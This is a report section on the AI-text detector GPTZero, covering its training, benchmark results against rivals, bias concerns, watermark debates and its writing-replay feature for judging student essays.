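GPTZero's engineers used *supervised training*. They gave a program documents labelled as human or AI, and training adjusted the program to make its answers match the labels. Adam and colleagues, who all worked at GPTZero, list more than 28 million documents in the training database. Most are news and web articles, but 234,000 are essays. The team took some documents from public collections and generated others with commercial and open-source models.

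A program trained this way can learn a difference that is irrelevant to whether a human or an AI wrote the text. In one collection of scientific papers, a human text was entirely in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, while an AI text had normal capitals. A classifier could score well on such a collection just by checking for capital letters. The engineers look for these shortcuts before training. They also study the results that users dispute to find kinds of writing that need more training examples.

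The finished classifier gives each document three probabilities: Human, AI and Mixed. The Mixed class removes an ambiguity in detectors with only two classes, where a score of "50% AI" could mean either that half the text is certainly AI-written or that there is a 50% chance that all of it is.

The AI class has three subclasses: Pure AI, Polished (a person wrote it and an AI improved it) and AI Paraphrased (an AI wrote it and an AI reworded it). When the subclass is uncertain, the program reports only the broader class, so a student's draft that was corrected by an AI may be labeled "AI" instead of "Polished". A later step changes low-confidence AI and Mixed results to Human, which favors the writer.

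Each sentence also gets its own probability of being AI-written. To produce both kinds of result, training minimizes *D* + α*S*, where *D* measures the errors on whole documents, *S* measures the errors on sentences, and α sets how much the sentence errors count. Sentences are classified only as human or AI, because the engineers had no clear criterion for a mixed one. A separate feature, Deep Scan, estimates how much each sentence affected the overall result.

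### The company's own tests

Adam and colleagues tested GPTZero and two commercial rivals on five kinds of writing, using 1,000 human texts and 1,000 AI texts for each kind. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast each wrote a quarter of the AI texts. The table shows the percentage of AI texts that each detector detected.

| Kind of text | GPTZero | Pangram | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|
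| Scientific abstracts | 99.2 | 87.2 | 95.1 |
| Creative writing | 97.4 | 96.0 | 92.1 |
| Essays | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.2 |
| Paper reviews | 99.7 | 97.2 | 94.9 |
| Product reviews | 98.3 | 88.8 | 82.6 |

GPTZero's false-positive rate was below 1% in all five. Its overall accuracy of 99.8% on essays implies that it wrongly flagged at most two of the 1,000 human texts. GPTZero's lead over Pangram came mainly from abstracts and product reviews, and it had no lead on essays, which matter most to teachers. The best of the four open-source detectors caught only 42% of the AI essays.

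Another test used 1,000 AI texts altered by paraphrasing techniques and nine commercial services to escape detection. GPTZero caught 93.5% of them, compared with 57.3% for Originality and 49.7% for Pangram. However, GPTZero's engineers had trained their classifier on output from the same nine services. The result shows that GPTZero can detect text altered by familiar methods, but it is weaker evidence of how well it handles new ones.

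To test the classifier on polished text, the team had AI models improve human documents and ran 4,631 of the results through it. It correctly labeled 4,175 (90%) as polished. It labeled 247 as AI, 205 as human and 4 as mixed. On average, the documents it labeled as AI had changed more from the originals than those it labeled as human. The team's definition of polished text excludes documents that the AI barely changed, so the 90% figure doesn't cover very light proofreading.

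One of the paper's examples shows why polished text is hard to classify. A student wrote, with many spelling mistakes, that the house in a memoir was nice and comfortable, and supported this with the memoir's mentions of cooking and Cuban music. The model was asked only to polish the passage, but it added that these details "help paint a cozy, caring atmosphere", which the student had not said.

The paper doesn't make clear exactly which texts produced the figures for the five kinds of writing. Its appendix describes different datasets from the main text, with only 200 essays, and with abstracts written by Mistral models instead of the four models named above. A footnote that should link to the data contains placeholder text. The appendix may be left over from an earlier draft. Adam and colleagues themselves warn that the field has no standard test sets, which makes it easy to choose ones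 that make a detector look good.

### Independent tests

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested GPTZero, Pangram, Originality and an open-source detector on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on counterparts written by four AI models. Jabarian and Imas, both University of Chicago researchers, reported no financial conflict of interest. GPTZero wrongly flagged no human-written résumés, 1% of news articles and 2.4% of Amazon reviews, which averaged about 80 words. It missed at most 7% of the AI texts in any category.

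Those results may make all four detectors look better than they are. For each kind of text, Jabarian and Imas set each detector's cutoff at the point where it performed best on their own sample, which an ordinary user can't do. They also included no student essays.

Pangram did best and was the only detector that could keep false positives at or below 0.5% without missing many more AI texts. It also worked well on passages under 50 words and on text disguised by a commercial tool, while GPTZero was unreliable on both. GPTZero's 2026 test found the opposite for disguised text. Both companies had released new versions by then, and GPTZero had trained on the services in its test, so both results may be right. But Pangram also did slightly better in the independent 2026 study by Dycke and colleagues when the task was to find documents at least half AI-written.

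GPTZero's *Show your work, not just your words* claims that version 5.0 wrongly flags fewer than 0.03% of human texts, and only 0.002% of those over 300 words. The company also claims that its detector catches more than 99% of texts from recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5. Jabarian and Imas had found a false-positive rate of 1% for news articles. In the earlier example of a school with 20 AI essays in 1,000, that rate would make about a third of the flags wrong, while a rate of 0.03% would make only one or two in a hundred wrong.

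### Writers using a second language

An average false-positive rate can hide a much higher one for a particular group. Detectors commonly look for predictable wording, and someone with a smaller English vocabulary may write more predictably. GPTZero's founder, Edward Tian, acknowledged the problem in 2023, when he, Curl and Huang wrote in *Invitation for Public Input on Generative AI* that detectors disproportionately flagged the work of non-native English speakers, citing a study by Liang and colleagues.

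GPTZero says it has since corrected for this. In the company's test of version 5.0, the classifier flagged none of 10,402 student essays from the PERSUADE 2.0 collection, including 914 by English learners and 1,172 by students with disabilities. That is encouraging, but finding no errors in 914 essays is statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.3%. The result would also mean less if the classifier had trained on essays from the same collection. GPTZero's good results in 24 languages are for texts written in those languages, not for English written by people who learned it later.

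### Universities that have stopped using detectors

At least a dozen universities, including Northwestern, Georgetown and NYU, have switched off the detector made by Turnitin, a plagiarism-checking company, according to an Inside Higher Ed report summarized in Duke Kunshan University's campus newsletter, *AI × Learning* (2026). They cited false positives and bias against non-native writers. Yale, Vanderbilt, Johns Hopkins and Indiana discourage or forbid using a detector's result as the only evidence of cheating. Teachers are turning instead to oral exams, handwritten work and assignments that show how a student reached the final version.

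Those universities switched off Turnitin's product, not GPTZero's, so their decisions don't show that GPTZero makes the same errors. GPTZero says more than 3,500 colleges use its detector. But a lower error rate would not solve the universities' main problem, which is that an accused student can't easily disprove a judgment based on style. GPTZero says its results should not be used to punish anyone or as a final verdict.

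### What GPTZero has said about the alternatives

In July 2023, when GPTZero was six months old, Tian and two outside researchers, Curl and Huang, sent a comment to the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. They wrote that watermarks produce few false positives and that logs of AI output could verify a text's origin "with high certainty". They described classifiers as "useful as a first pass" but not certain to be accurate, especially as AI improved, and proposed combining classifiers with output logs. If a platform's methods gave conflicting results for a post, the platform could mark it as disputed and let the writer appeal.

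The combination makes sense because a log can confirm a classifier's result for essay (a), and a classifier can still flag essay (c), which no company has logged. But the comment also noted that logs intrude on privacy and are expensive to maintain. The European Code of Practice made logging optional, and Anthropic and OpenAI chose watermarks for text.

Tian and his co-authors supported telling people when they are reading AI-generated content, but warned that broad labelling requirements could lead readers to ignore the labels. GPTZero does not appear to have published a position on C2PA's content credentials or on the European marking rules.

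The company made a stronger case for its own product in October 2024, when Google released its watermarking method as open source. In *Google's New AI Detection Watermarking*, Tian, Cui and Adam wrote that watermarks "might be one step" toward a solution. They praised Google for apparently preserving the quality of the text, but noted that its watermark could not identify output from ChatGPT or Claude and that its detector was not available to the public. They said GPTZero would be the first to integrate the detector if Google offered secure and reliable access.

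Such an offer could be very useful. Suppose GPTZero had the 97% recall and 1% false-positive rate from the school example, and the school had 20 AI essays in 1,000. About 66% of the essays it flagged would be AI-written. Now suppose the school tested each flagged essay for a watermark, using a detector that catches 80% of watermarked texts and wrongly flags 1% of others. If all the AI essays came from services that watermark their text, and the two detectors made independent errors, about 99% of the essays flagged by both would be AI-written. A negative watermark test would do less to clear a student. About 29% of the flagged essays without a detectable watermark would still be AI-written, or 54% if only half the AI essays came from services that watermark.

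Tian and colleagues argued that AI companies have little reason to make their text easy to detect, because some customers want to pass it off as their own. OpenAI's decision to hold back its first watermark supports this. OpenAI feared a watermark might harm some people, and TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it* described them as users the company wanted to attract. Both concern for users and business interest therefore gave OpenAI a reason to withhold the watermark.

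The events of 2026 support the argument only in part. Anthropic and OpenAI both now watermark text, although Anthropic says it applies its mark worldwide because it does not yet have a lasting way to limit it by region. The conflict of interest could explain why both companies limit who can use their text detectors, but security could explain it equally well. OpenAI has released public tools for identifying its images and audio, which suggests that it does not object to detection in general.

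**The demand for unmarked text.** Tian and colleagues argue that even if every company watermarked its models, people would still want text without a mark, so someone would have to act as an independent "source of truth". The first half of this argument is strong, because downloadable models remain available and OpenAI's October plan covered ChatGPT only in the EU, so an American student's ChatGPT essay might carry no mark. Platforms have also kept adopting classifiers. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reported in August that the newsletter service Substack had built in Pangram's detector. But the need for independent detection doesn't make any detector accurate enough to be a source of truth, and Tian had called classifiers a first pass in 2023.

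**The dilemma over access.** In August 2026, GPTZero's technology chief, Alex Cui, responded to Anthropic's announcement in an X post summarized by Duke Kunshan University. Cui reported that watermarks did not survive intense paraphrasing or a complete rewrite by a person. Cui also argued that adversaries can train against a public watermark detector, while a private one goes untested.

Anthropic agrees that a complete rewrite removes its mark, and OpenAI's figures show that detection falls quickly with editing. The dilemma over access is less convincing, because Anthropic and OpenAI both give approved researchers access, which lets outsiders test the detectors without giving everyone unlimited attempts to defeat them.

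GPTZero faces the same dilemma. Anyone can run a draft through its public detector, change the draft and try again. Its model design is proprietary, so outsiders can measure its errors but can't fully examine their causes. GPTZero's main advantage is that it can retrain the classifier when people find a new way to disguise AI-written text. The new version will also work on older texts, whereas a company can't add an improved watermark to essays already in circulation.

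### A detector owned by a writing company

GPTZero has a commercial interest in these arguments because its detector would be less valuable if watermarks worked well for everyone. Lichtenberg puts its recurring revenue at $30 million a year. GPTZero's new owner, Superhuman (formerly Grammarly), helps people write with AI. Tian and Cui now lead Superhuman's "authenticity" team, which is building their detection technology into the company's writing software.

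Dina (2026), in *Superhuman buys GPTZero*, calls the purchase ironic and describes it as a bet that "made by a human" can become a product. Superhuman similarly compares human writing to organic food and handmade goods, which became more valuable as industrial production spread. By that reasoning, the company can profit both from helping people write with AI and from certifying what they wrote without it.

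GPTZero's argument about conflicts of interest now applies to its own parent company, Superhuman. GPTZero is still independent of the companies that make the leading models, but Superhuman is in the business of writing with AI. Much of what Superhuman's customers produce is polished text, so it has a reason to want GPTZero to treat polishing leniently. That could benefit students who only had their grammar corrected, but it could also hide more substantial help. There is no evidence that the purchase has changed any of GPTZero's results.

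### Recording how a person wrote

GPTZero also offers writers a way to defend themselves. Its *writing replay* records a document's edits so a teacher can spend about a minute watching how an essay was written. The 2023 comment to the president's advisers described an early version, and GPTZero (2024) announced a fuller set of authorship tools that September.

A browser extension builds the replay from the document's revision history in Google Docs, while GPTZero's own editor records the writing as it happens. The report shows each session, marks large pastes and previews their contents. It also scores how natural the typing looks, based on pauses, bursts and corrections. The writer can share the report through a link.

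The report is closer to a content credential than to a classifier, because it documents how someone made the text and needs the writer's cooperation. Like a credential, it is weak against a student who retypes a chatbot's answer. The typing score might flag a student who copies steadily from start to finish, but might also count against someone who dictates or uses assistive software. GPTZero calls the report "evidence of process, not a verdict" and recommends using it with the detector.

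### What GPTZero shows for the four essays

GPTZero would very probably flag essay (a), since it missed only three of 1,000 AI essays in the company's test. It would report that an AI wrote the essay, but not that the AI was Claude.

The result for essay (b) depends on how much Claude changed. If Claude corrected a few commas, GPTZero would probably classify the essay as human, though its published test of polished text doesn't cover that case. After heavier corrections, "Polished" is the most likely result, with about a 5% chance of "AI". The teacher could not tell from a "Polished" result, even a correct one, whether the student had asked only for grammar corrections.

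Essay (c) most needs a classifier, but the company's main tests provide the least evidence about it. All four models in those tests are commercial services, and Adam and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier can do poorly on weaker models such as GPT-2 and OPT. The classifier would probably still catch an essay from a good recent open model, because its training data includes text from open models, but the 99.7% figure doesn't measure how well it detects such essays.

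GPTZero could label essay (d) AI, Mixed or Human. The company's test of disguised text covered alterations by software, not a student's own rewriting, and GPTZero has no category for a sentence that is half Claude's and half the student's. Writing replay could help more if the student worked in a recorded document. For essay (d), it would show the student pasting in Claude's draft all at once and then changing it. For essay (b), it would show the student typing a draft and then adding Claude's corrections.
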